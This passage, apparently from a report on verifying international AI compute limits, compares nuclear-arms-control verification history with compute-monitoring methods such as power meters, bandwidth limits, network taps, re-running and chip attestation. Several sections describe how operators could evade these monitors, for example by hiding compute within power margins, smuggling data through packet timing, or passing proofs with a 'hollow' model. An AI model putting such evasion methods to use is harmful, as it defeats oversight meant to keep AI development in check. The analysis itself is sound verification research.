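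| Method | Error factor | 95 per cent range for a 150-kiloton test | Chance that a 200-kiloton test looks legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| P waves only | 2 | 75 to 300 | 21% |
| Several types of wave combined | 1.5 | 100 to 225 | 8% |
| Seismic methods at a calibrated site | 1.3 | 115 to 195 | 2% |

American defence officials told Congress that a factor-of-2 uncertainty in yield estimates would let the Soviet Union test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply. Van der Vink and Paine point out that such a test had about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to comply and was just as likely to look larger than 600 kilotons, because a cheating state cannot choose the direction of a random error. Even with this uncertainty, the chance that three tests of 200 kilotons would all look legal is below 1 per cent.

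Random error causes more trouble for a state that complies but tests close to the limit. If it conducts three tests at exactly 150 kilotons, there is a seven in eight chance that at least one will appear too large. The United States and the Soviet Union both tested near the limit, so some estimates above it were to be expected. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, and the same method put about as many American tests over the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, likewise attributed accusations of Soviet cheating to a failure to allow for geology.

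A side agreement known as the "whoops" clause excused one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. The treaty also required each side to supply data on two tests from every geologically distinct area, which would have helped settle the bias correction. But this requirement took effect only when both sides ratified the treaty, and the US Senate held back partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The data that could have eased their doubts did not arrive until June 1988. In the meantime, the Reagan administration repeatedly reported "likely" Soviet violations.

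*Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, supported the doubts, saying that distant seismic stations could not measure yields accurately enough to verify compliance. Van der Vink and Paine, however, said that officials exaggerated the uncertainty because they wanted to put off a complete ban on testing. The two were not neutral, since Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But a former Pentagon official gave their account some support, writing in 1988 that some colleagues saw the limitations of the administration's preferred method as a virtue because discussing it used up time.

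The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the same factor of 2 as adequate. They reasoned that they would detect a sustained programme of illegal tests, and that one or two such tests would bring the Soviet Union little advantage. By the 1980s the measurements were no worse, but the government's view had changed on how much a violation would matter and whether limits on testing were desirable at all.

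The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields on site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how fast it shortens. A faster shock wave means a larger explosion. Calculating the yield also requires knowing the properties of the rock and the exact position of the cable. For a test near the limit, an error of one metre in that position changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

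The method gave foreign inspectors much more access than distant seismic stations did. They would spend about ten weeks at the site before each test, and would need to collect rock samples and see the outside of the bomb's container, which could reveal the design of some weapons. The cable could also pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, which contains information about how the bomb works. American engineers designed their recorder to avoid capturing the pulse, and the United States decided it could accept Soviet inspectors with similar equipment.

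In return, the administration expected an error factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment found that seismic stations could be about as accurate once the parties had calibrated the test site by using CORRTEX on a few explosions. A short period of close access could therefore replace inspectors at every test. Seismic stations could also detect a secret test elsewhere, whereas CORRTEX works only if the state announces the test in advance.

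In 1988 each side measured one of the other's explosions. CORRTEX measurements of the American explosion gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, according to a newspaper report cited by van der Vink and Paine. Soviet seismologists estimated 140 kilotons, and the American government said the test was clearly within the limit. All three claims could be true, given the known measurement error. The treaty was ratified on 11 December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

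Two estimates of the same training run can also differ by a factor of two, so developers who train close to a limit would face the same suspicion. Governments could reduce this suspicion by testing their estimation methods on runs of known size before the limit takes effect, and by agreeing in advance how to treat an estimate slightly above the limit.

### Pass or fail behind an information barrier

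Seismologists can measure an explosion without seeing the bomb, but an inspector confirming that a state is giving up plutonium from its warheads has to measure the secret object itself. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. They wanted to place plutonium from weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring so that it could never return to military use. But the plutonium's shape, mass and composition were classified, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other countries make nuclear weapons.

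Thomas Shea led the IAEA's side of the Trilateral Initiative. According to his *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001), the participants considered every measurement method they could identify and found that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They decided to let the instruments take full measurements but to hide the numbers behind an information barrier.

The owner places a sealed container in a closed measuring system. Detectors record the gamma rays and neutrons that come from it, and a computer inside the barrier uses them to answer three questions:

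- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Does it hold at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, which is typical of weapons?
- Is the mass of plutonium above an agreed minimum?

The display outside shows only a pass or fail result, so an inspector learns whether the mass exceeds the minimum, but not by how much. If anyone opens the enclosure, a security circuit shuts the system down.

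The plutonium test checks for a minimum amount, whereas a limit on training compute would set a maximum, which is harder to verify. The plutonium test covers only the containers brought to the detector. A state that wants credit for giving up plutonium gains nothing by leaving containers out, but one that wants to hide a large training run has every reason to leave it out.

Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* lists four levels of ambition that the participants considered. The highest would have tracked warheads from the moment they were removed from their missiles. The participants chose the second-lowest, accepting classified plutonium without trying to show that it came from a warhead, because identifying real warheads would have put more secrets at risk.

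They thought it might matter strategically if a state secretly took back about 1 per cent of the monitored material, and they used this as a rough standard for deciding how many containers to check. If 1 per cent of the containers in a large store are bad, inspectors must test about 300 chosen at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad container.

The hardest problem was trusting the device. The country that owned the plutonium had to build the device on its own territory and certify that no secrets could escape. The IAEA then had to satisfy itself that the same country had not rigged the device to show a pass. The IAEA's normal methods for checking equipment would have broken the secrecy rules. The participants planned to use reference samples, some that should pass and some that should fail, but the owner's security officials would have had to certify those too.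 In 2001 Shea called this the most challenging task for the IAEA. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, still lists it as unresolved.

In 2002 the project's working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification, which seems optimistic given the difficulty with the device. The project ended for political reasons before anyone could test that conclusion. The new George W. Bush administration did not support it, the Russian government under Vladimir Putin had lost interest, and neither country signed an agreement to use the system. Scientists continued the work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

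### Tags that turn a number into a ban

An information barrier examines one object at a time, so it cannot show how many objects a state has. In *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (1989), Steve Fetter and Thomas Garwin proposed a way to check a total without counting every item. The parties make as many tags as the agreement allows items, and the owner must attach one to each item it keeps. The tags must be practically impossible to copy or transfer to another item. This turns the numerical limit into a ban on untagged items, so any item without a tag is a violation, however many others there are.

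For example, suppose that a treaty allows 1,000 missiles and a state has 1,200. If the missiles have no tags, an inspector who sees 20 of them learns nothing about the total. If 1,000 of them have tags and the inspector sees 20 at random, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will be untagged. With an excess of only 100 missiles, the chance falls to 85 per cent. A single photograph of an untagged missile, or one found by accident, could also prove a violation.

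Tags also protect some secrets. A state with 1,000 tags but only 700 missiles can leave 300 tags unused, and its rival learns only that it has no more than 1,000 missiles. The state doesn't have to publish its missiles' locations, although it could record them in a cryptographically sealed list and open only the entries that inspectors choose.

The calculation assumes that inspectors see a random sample. A cheating state would keep its untagged missiles away from them, so the real chance of detection depends on how many places inspectors and satellites can watch. Tags reduce the work at each place but not the number of places where a violation could be. For AI, tags would suit a limit on the number of chips, but not a limit on training runs.

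### Iraq and the search for nothing

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The UN needed to know only whether Iraq still had any of these weapons or was working on them.

Inspectors had good reason to search beyond the sites Iraq declared. Before the war, the IAEA had regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear facilities, but Iraq had nearly developed a nuclear weapon elsewhere. Baker gives this as the main reason governments later strengthened nuclear inspections worldwide. After the war, Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological programme for several years. Inspectors learned of them only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

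Because the banned items were small and easy to move, inspectors might have to look almost anywhere. Saddam's many palaces were large enough to hold weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was in charge of hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors needed to visit its buildings and question its staff. The same office protected Saddam from assassination, so anyone who learned enough about it to rule out hidden weapons would also learn how to get past his guards.

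Saddam's fear was realistic. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that the United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's personal security.

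Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American leaders generally took the obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Washington only needed to know whether it was, but even a neutral monitor would have had to see the palaces and the security office to find out, and Saddam could not have been sure that none of the monitor's staff worked for the CIA.

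Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that no inspections could have proved that Iraq had no programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors, with permanent access to every possible site, could have satisfied the United States at far lower cost than a war. They also claim that Iraq would have accepted such inspections, and avoided the war, if the inspections had not endangered the regime. This claim is less certain, because it assumes that the United States mainly wanted to disarm Iraq and would have left Saddam in power once it was sure that he had complied.

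The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the occupying powers set up to look for the weapons, then searched the country without needing the government's consent and established that there were none.

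## The case for a yes-or-no check on AI compute

Inspectors in Iraq could not search the palaces for weapons without learning how Saddam Hussein protected himself. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that software can avoid this problem. Two governments can agree on a program and read all of its code in advance to confirm that it keeps and transmits only the agreed answer. They cannot check a human inspector's memory this way. One government then runs the program on its private data, and the other receives only the result and evidence that the right program ran on the right data.

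In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such a program would let states accept more openness. This approach is also easier to apply to AI than to plutonium. The Trilateral Initiative had to build detectors to turn a secret object into numbers before it could hide those numbers, whereas a computation already consists of data.

Scher and Thiergart have a similar aim for compute limits: an operator should be able to show that its chips took no part in a large training run while revealing as little as possible about what they did. The method must also work against a state with the money and skill to cheat. They point out that wide access can make up for immature technology. Inspectors who are allowed to read all the code on a set of chips can already tell whether the chips are training a large model, and better devices would let them do so with less intrusion.

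The rule also has to be narrow. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries could turn broad aims into concrete claims that each can check. "No training run used more than 10^27 FLOP" is such a claim, while "no dangerous AI" is too broad. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

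The government doing the checking may have secrets of its own. Harack's example is a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons, which would itself contain dangerous information. A developer who saw the questions in advance could also train a model to pass. A compute limit mostly avoids this problem because the limit is a public number. The verifier only has to keep secret which records it will examine, and only until the operator can no longer change them.

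### Proving a total without revealing it

Suppose a country's three data centres used 4, 3 and 2 million chip-hours in one quarter, and a treaty allows 10 million in total. If the chips are H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 10 million chip-hours come to 1.4×10^25 FLOP. A country below the cap cannot have used more than that much compute on any model during the quarter.

Each site first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its number:

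commitment = g^v × h^r (mod p)

Here v is the site's chip-hours in millions, r is a random number that the site keeps secret, and g, h and p are large public numbers. "Mod p" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. Any other value of v fits the same commitment with a different r, so the commitment does not reveal v. But finding that r is too hard in practice, so the site cannot later claim a different v.

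Anyone can add the hidden numbers by multiplying the commitments:

g^4 h^r1 × g^3 h^r2 × g^2 h^r3 = g^9 h^(r1 + r2 + r3) (mod p)

The rival can do this multiplication but cannot read the 9. Dividing g^10 by the result gives a commitment to 10 − 9 = 1, the unused part of the allowance. The country must then prove that this hidden number is not negative, using a method called a range proof.

It writes the unused allowance as a four-digit binary number, 0001, and commits to each digit separately. It then proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits, multiplied by 8, 4, 2 and 1, add up to the unused allowance. For each digit, it shows that it knows a secret random number that fits the commitment to either 0 or 1, without revealing which. Four binary digits can express only the numbers from 0 to 15, so if the sites had committed to 12 million hours, the proof would fail because the difference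 would be −2. A real system would count single chip-hours and use 24 digits.

The rival learns that the committed total is at most 10 million, but not the exact total or any site's share. Repeated answers could narrow these down. The rival can count three commitments, but the country could hide the number of sites by adding a few commitments to zero. Each site must prove that its own number is not negative, since a commitment to −5 million would cancel out 5 million of real use elsewhere.

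An ordinary computer can do the calculation because it involves only three numbers. Proving every step of a training run with the same secrecy is much harder. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes such zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, as still very computationally demanding for AI.

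The range proof does not establish that the inputs are true. If the first site used 8 million chip-hours but committed to 4 million, the real total would be 13 million and the proof would still succeed. It would also succeed if the sum left out a fourth site with 5 million chip-hours, a problem that supporters of a full inventory emphasise. The commitment does make a false figure risky, because a site that has committed to 4 million cannot revise that figure if inspectors find records of 8 million.

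Getting a true number from each site is therefore harder than the cryptography. The table lists the main methods, roughly from least to most access.

| Method | Result | Access | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and estimates of power supply | Whether a site is too small to exceed a facility limit | None | Available now |
| Power meter | An upper bound on undeclared computing | A meter at the site and a description of the declared work | Laboratory tests on single chips |
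| Bandwidth limits | Whether groups of chips could have trained one model together | Wiring, network equipment and cameras | Mostly existing parts |
| Network taps | Whether sampled traffic matches the declared work | Digital fingerprints of all traffic, and the data behind a sample | Designs and early pilots |
| Re-running declared work | Whether the work took place as described | Code, data and model weights, inside a secure facility | Early pilots |
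| Attestation | Whether a chip's signed record meets the rule | Everything the chip or an attached device records | Commercial versions that a state could probably defeat |

### Large sites seen from outside

A state can check a high facility limit by unilateral monitoring. Satellites can photograph a site's buildings, cooling equipment and substations, which together limit how much electricity it can use. If one H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the limit of about 10,000 H100s in *A Narrow Path* corresponds to 14 megawatts, and Aguirre's limit of about 100,000 to 140 megawatts. A site that can draw only 100 megawatts is therefore within Aguirre's limit, whether or not it holds AI chips.

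Analysts converting a site's power into computing capacity have to assume the most efficient chips the site could contain. If newer chips do twice as much computing per watt, 140 megawatts could supply 200,000 H100-equivalents, and analysts could clear only sites below 70 megawatts. A 100-megawatt site full of older chips would comply, but analysts could not confirm that from outside, so the site would need a closer check.

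Satellite images are suitable only for checking high limits. The lowest tier in the proposals compared earlier, 16 H100s, would need about 22 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to more robust methods. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for secret data centres, partly because better distributed training could let many small sites work as one. An image can help show how large a site is, but not which training run it contributed to.

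### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation on a chip uses energy, so a meter on the power supply should limit how much computing the operator can hide. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how tight that limit is when the operator is trying to deceive the meter. They divide the energy used over a period into three parts:

E = (energy per declared operation × declared operations) + (energy per hidden operation × hidden operations) + overhead

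The verifier can read only the total, E. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The verifier can therefore raise an alarm only when E exceeds the most that honest work could have used. A cheating operator runs the declared work as cheaply as possible, keeps the overhead low and spends the energy it has saved on hidden work:

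largest hidden work = (range of declared energy per operation × declared operations + range of overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues use β for the smaller of the two limits on hidden work, measured as a share of the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. If declared work uses a share h of that capacity, and hidden work uses a format γ times as fast, then β is at most (1 − h) × γ.

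The unknown quantities were measured on Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. In the first experiment, a chip multiplied matrices in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory location. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers chosen to use a lot of energy. The number format had the largest effect, changing the energy by a factor of 13.5. The data changed it by a factor of almost two, and the memory location by only 4 per cent. If the verifier can confirm that the declared work used a 16-bit format, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules.

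In the second experiment, the chip's idle power varied from 62.9 watts when cold to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. With the meter's error included, the uncertainty was 41.2 watts. In the third, the researchers added increasing numbers of 8-bit operations to a fixed job within a ten-second period. Each extra operation used at least 0.51 picojoules.

The chip can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 0.51 picojoules each, that many hidden operations would use 159 watts. The worst case comes when declared work takes up 42 per cent of capacity:

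β = 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 41.2 ÷ 159 ≈ 1.16

The time limit gives the same figure, since 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. Hidden 8-bit work runs twice as fast as work in the declared format, so a power meter alone could miss more computing than the whole machine could do in that format. A share of 42 per cent is normal for real training runs. If declared work took up 90 per cent of capacity, the time limit alone would hold hidden work to 0.2.

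The figure of 1.16 assumes that the operator gets the best value of every quantity at once, which may be impossible. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tried a real attack. An honest run did its declared work on data that took more energy to process, then idled. A cheating run did the same number of operations on data that took less energy and used the energy it saved for hidden work. The two runs' totals matched closely enough to avoid an alarm, and the hidden work reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The most an operator could hide therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

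More information lowers the upper figure. The last column in the table applies each share to the hypothetical country with 400,000 H100-equivalents, whose chips could perform about 1.3×10^28 operations a year at peak speed. The column is only an illustration, because the shares come from single A100s.

| What the verifier knows (each row adds to the one above) | β | Hidden operations it could miss in a year |
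|---|---|---|
| Energy use and the declared number format | 1.16 | 1.5×10^28 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 | 4.3×10^27 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as two tested AI workloads | 0.071 | 9×10^26 |
| The chip was warm throughout | 0.059 | 7×10^26 |

With everything in the last row, the meter could just about rule out a hidden run of 10^27 FLOP over a year. For a limit of 10^25 FLOP, it would be about 70 times too coarse. Besides the meter, this precision requires the verifier to re-run the operator's code and know the clock speed of the operator's chips. No current method for learning the clock speed is ready to deploy, and without it, β stays near 1 even if the verifier re-runs the work.

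The third row assumes that a cheater's hidden operations use at least as much energy as the tested workloads, which were built from a layer of a real language model and used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. Multiplying zeros uses the least energy but is useless for training. Other useful work, however, might use less than the tested workloads. Kimpson and colleagues also read the energy from a counter on the chip rather than from an external meter, and did not extend the calculation to a whole data centre. An external meter would add errors and include cooling, so the real margins would probably be wider. Power readings are more useful as a cross-check on other evidence than as a threshold check on their own.

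### Slow connections between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart propose bandwidth limits that would keep chips in small groups with slow connections to the outside. Their example uses groups of 128 H100s, which they call pods.

One example uses Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. When many pods train one model, each must regularly send out its gradients (the corrections it has calculated for the model's parameters) and receive the average from the others. With 405 billion parameters at 16 bits each, that is about 810 gigabytes in each direction every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second. A pod that answers users' questions has to move only text, which even on generous assumptions takes 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less.

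Developers can train with less communication. In experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite, pods exchanged results only once every hundred or more steps with little loss, and another method compressed gradients 117-fold. These experiments used much smaller models or covered only fine-tuning, but Scher and Thiergart assume the two methods would work together on a large model, reducing the required bandwidth to 13.1 megabytes per second. They propose a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which would slow such a run about a hundredfold while leaving enough bandwidth for text.

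A developer could try to get around the limit by putting different layers of one model on different pods and passing only intermediate results between them. In one example, this setup would train on 12.5 tokens per second, compared with 2.6 million for Llama. Even a hundredfold improvement would leave it about 2,000 times slower.

A single pod can still train a model. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 128 H100s need about six years to perform 10^25 FLOP but only seven and a half months to perform 10^24. This pod size would therefore work for a limit of 10^25 or higher, while the strictest limit proposed so far, 10^24, would need smaller pods or additional checks.

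This method is close to an ideal threshold check because the verifier learns that a large run was impractical but learns nothing about what the chips did. The verifier has to inspect the wiring and needs cameras to confirm that nobody adds a connection. Scher and Thiergart judged the method feasible within two years, mostly with existing technology.

The bandwidth limit would interfere with legitimate work. Loading Llama onto a pod would take about 75 days at that speed, so the operator would need short periods of fast connection, perhaps every 48 hours, under some other form of supervision. The link might also be too slow for images and video. The method would become less effective if developers came to use most of their training compute to generate synthetic data, because that is inference, which the slow link permits. The European Commission's guidelines already count that compute towards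 the threshold, so a bandwidth limit could miss some of the compute that a limit on training runs would cover.

### Fingerprints of everything that enters and leaves

A network tap can copy or inspect the data on a cable without slowing it down. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing taps on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. The proposed device computes hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The device sends only the hashes to the verifier, and the operator keeps the data.

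Later the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work would have produced it. The verifier sees the outcome but not the data. If the operator has misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, however many records there are.

A cheating operator might smuggle results out in details that a hash does not expose, such as the exact timing of packets or unused header fields. The device therefore re-times the packets and fills those fields with random numbers, which the two sides generate jointly so neither controls them. The operator may fear that the device sends more than hashes. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so it can recalculate the hashes itself. Neither side needs to trust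 a processor that the other has built, a problem the Trilateral Initiative never solved.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team. The design makes it hard to get the results of a secret training run out of the building, but it does not directly prevent the run. It works only if guards or cameras can rule out secret connections, and it does not cover undeclared sites.

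Taps on the links between chips would provide direct evidence of training, but they are harder to build. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya leaves open whether the split light signal would need amplification and whether manufacturers could produce enough taps with sufficient capacity.

Taps can also support an absence check, such as confirming that a site does only inference. Verifying a ban on certain AI research would require much more access. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers reviewing training runs for new methods and scanning users' prompts and models' outputs for signs of banned work, assuming inspectors have already located the vast majority of AI chips. The result might still be a yes or no, but the monitoring would cover almost everything the chips did.

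### From weight snapshots to re-running the work

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) laid out an early plan for checking training runs. Chips would occasionally log a fingerprint of the model weights held in their memory. The developer would keep a record of how it had trained each model, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. If a logged fingerprint did not match any declared training run, the developer would have to explain it.

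Sampling works well for large violations. A run of 10^27 FLOP spread over a year would occupy about 79,000 of the hypothetical country's 400,000 chips, or about a fifth. If the logs lasted all year and the operator could not alter them, inspectors who examined 14 random chips would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one used in the run. A run of 10^25 FLOP over the same year would occupy about 800 chips, and inspectors would need to examine around 1,500 for the same chance of detecting it.

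A snapshot still has to be matched with the declared training, and Scher and Thiergart describe later proposals for doing this. The operator gives a trusted data centre enough information to repeat part of the work. If the repeated part matches the record, the verifier can accept that the operator used the chips as declared during that time. The operator can then use the confirmed records for compute accounting. In principle, the data centre reports only whether the records match.

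The facility must hold code and weights to do this, and Scher and Thiergart warn that these may become some of a government's most sensitive secrets. Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides supervise. Its computers would use commitments from the original work to confirm that the operator had brought the true data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, similarly separates the devices that collect evidence from the isolated ones that evaluate it. It proposes zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they become practical.

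A cheater could also exploit technical gaps. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they can perform more operations than the workload strictly requires. An operator could hide other work in the difference. Rerunning an AI computation may also give slightly different results, and a check that tolerates these differences leaves some room for false records. Bandwidth limits avoid the first problem because they do not depend on records.

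### Records signed by the chip

With attestation, the chip itself supplies the evidence, and part of the technology is already on sale. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that a chip can prove to outsiders that it is genuine and has current security updates. Confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed part of the chip, can also prove which code ran there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that H100s already contain counters for operations, data transfers and power, which manufacturers could adapt to enforce a maximum.

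Baker and colleagues use these features for the first of six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check an agreement by itself. The chip would start only with approved system software. That software would sign a certificate for each piece of work, showing the code and data that produced a model. It would also have to prevent the operator from deleting certificates, since a missing one could hide a forbidden run. A verifier could then receive a pass or fail result without reading the certificates.

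They expect this layer to leave the smallest margin of error, because every other method has to infer from outside what the chip did. But they also think that current and upcoming AI chips are unlikely to be secure enough. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies. According to Intel, its own and AMD's technologies of this kind had 55 newly discovered vulnerabilities in 2024. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, so fixing one might mean replacing millions of chips. In an agreement between the United States and China, at least one side would also distrust some of the companies that designed or made the chips.

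Two of the other layers use separate devices, which are easier to secure and can sometimes be added to existing chips. One uses network taps, and the other combines power meters or similar sensors with checks on declared work. The remaining three layers are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and staff interviews. These are available now, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. They are also the most likely to expose a secret site, because devices at declared sites cannot record activity elsewhere.

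A more ambitious device would enforce the limit as well as check it. In the design that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe, a secure processor monitors everything entering and leaving the chip and blocks work that breaks the rules, such as a training run above an agreed size. Tampering would disable the chip. The two writers favour prevention because penalties might come too late to undo the harm from an advanced AI system. But a government might reasonably worry about a device that could turn off its data centres, especially in a crisis. To address this, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose publishing the design and requiring several parties to approve any change to the rules.

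Scher and Thiergart note that if the tamper protection were good enough, such chips could follow the rules without anyone knowing where they were. A threshold check would then need no list of sites, which is probably the strongest argument against requiring a full inventory. But the check would apply only to chips built or fitted with the device, and someone would still have to account for the millions made earlier.

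### Pilots and attacks in 2026

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) judged that, with serious effort, states could be able to verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. Some of the software already works between parties that are not enemies. In one demonstration they describe, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected each other's code, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. They consider current confidential computing good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to withstand attacks by the United States or China.

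Attacks published in 2026 support that caution. Kimpson and colleagues ran their own experiment with matched energy use and also cite two other studies. In one, software that classifies work from chip measurements became less accurate when operators disguised the work. In the other, a "hollow" model that needs hardly any computing passed zero-knowledge proofs of inference, so a valid proof did not show that the chips had been busy.

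Two companies are now building physical systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo does not give test results. The paper also reports that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

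Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project on two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute. The verification system is meant to check where the chips are, whether their activity matches the declared jobs, and which model is loaded on them. The institute's security team will attack it by faking attestations and power readings, opening secret network routes and tampering with the hardware. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails.

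One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computing from power use to within 10 per cent of H100 benchmarks. Meeting it would show only that the estimate works under benchmark conditions. In the A100 attack, a cheater hid 41 per cent of capacity with almost no change in energy use, so the institute's attempts to fake the power readings will be the more informative test.

Both companies develop the technology they are promoting, but Lucid is open about the remaining gaps. Citing a status report by Amodo, it says that physical audits, tap installation and the security of re-running facilities are behind schedule, and that adversarial testing of re-running has not begun. It calls its own system "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has yet worked out how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and Lucid expects the hardest part to be the number of devices and proving that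 each is correctly installed.

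## The case for a full inventory

Even if the devices these companies are building worked perfectly at every site a country declared, they would not show that the country had obeyed a limit on training runs. The claim that no training run used more than 10^27 FLOP covers every chip in the country, but a device can report only on the chips it monitors. A run at one undeclared data centre could make the claim false even if every check passed, just as a range proof still succeeds when the sum leaves out a site.

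*Verification for International AI Governance* traces the problem to the fact that a state can more easily prove that it has an AI capability than that it lacks one. It can demonstrate a capability, much as it can prove that it has nuclear weapons by detonating one, but no demonstration can prove that it lacks the capability. Similarly, it can show inspectors what one research team is doing, but it can't show them that there are no other teams.

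Limits on nuclear warheads raise the same difficulty. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, write that confirming a limit on warheads would require states to declare what they have at the outset. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the declarations were correct and complete. Most states have been reluctant to make such declarations.

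*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats completeness as a separate task. Inspectors must verify that a state's declared computing followed the rules and that it did no undeclared computing, whether at known data centres or on hidden chips. A state that wants to cheat will choose the route least likely to expose it. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 30 per cent at hidden ones, the state would cheat at hidden sites and face a 30 per cent chance of being caught, which even perfect devices at the declared sites would not raise. A state could also split a violation between declared and hidden chips, so each check would have to detect violations smaller than the limit, perhaps half its size.

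Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They derive three problems from it:

- Escape from control: no monitored facility may break the agreement.
- Uncontrolled acquisition: all new chips above the threshold must go to monitored facilities.
- Hidden capacity: inspectors must find all existing chips above the threshold and bring them into monitored facilities.

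The eight proposals they compare concentrate on escape, which power meters, network taps and attestation also address. As a crude last resort against escape, inspectors can cut the power to a site they cannot verify. Against acquisition, governments can halt production at the few factories that make advanced AI chips. Hidden capacity has no equivalent, because nobody can switch off a site they haven't found. Inspectors who cannot find hidden sites see only the computing that states choose to show. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect hidden capacity to decide whether verification succeeds.

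### What a known total can rule out

Compute accounting starts from a total because compliance is easier to prove when inspectors know how many chips exist. *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that when the total is known, every chip-hour a state can account for reduces what it could have used in secret.

Suppose the hypothetical country with 400,000 H100-equivalents accounts for everything that 380,000 of them did. The other 20,000, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, could perform about 2.5×10^26 FLOP in a year. They would need about four years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so inspectors could rule out a secret run of that size within the year without finding any of the missing chips. But they could not rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, which would take those chips about two weeks.

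If the inspectors did not know the total, they could account for 380,000 chips and still not know how many others there were. Knowing where each chip is matters less, because a reliable count could come from sales or factory records, and in this example the inspectors never needed to locate the missing chips.

The count could be wrong, since a state might make chips in secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* accepts this but notes that money and engineers committed to known chip production are not available for secret production, which may allow a rough estimate of how many chips a state could have hidden.

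### Random inspections need a list

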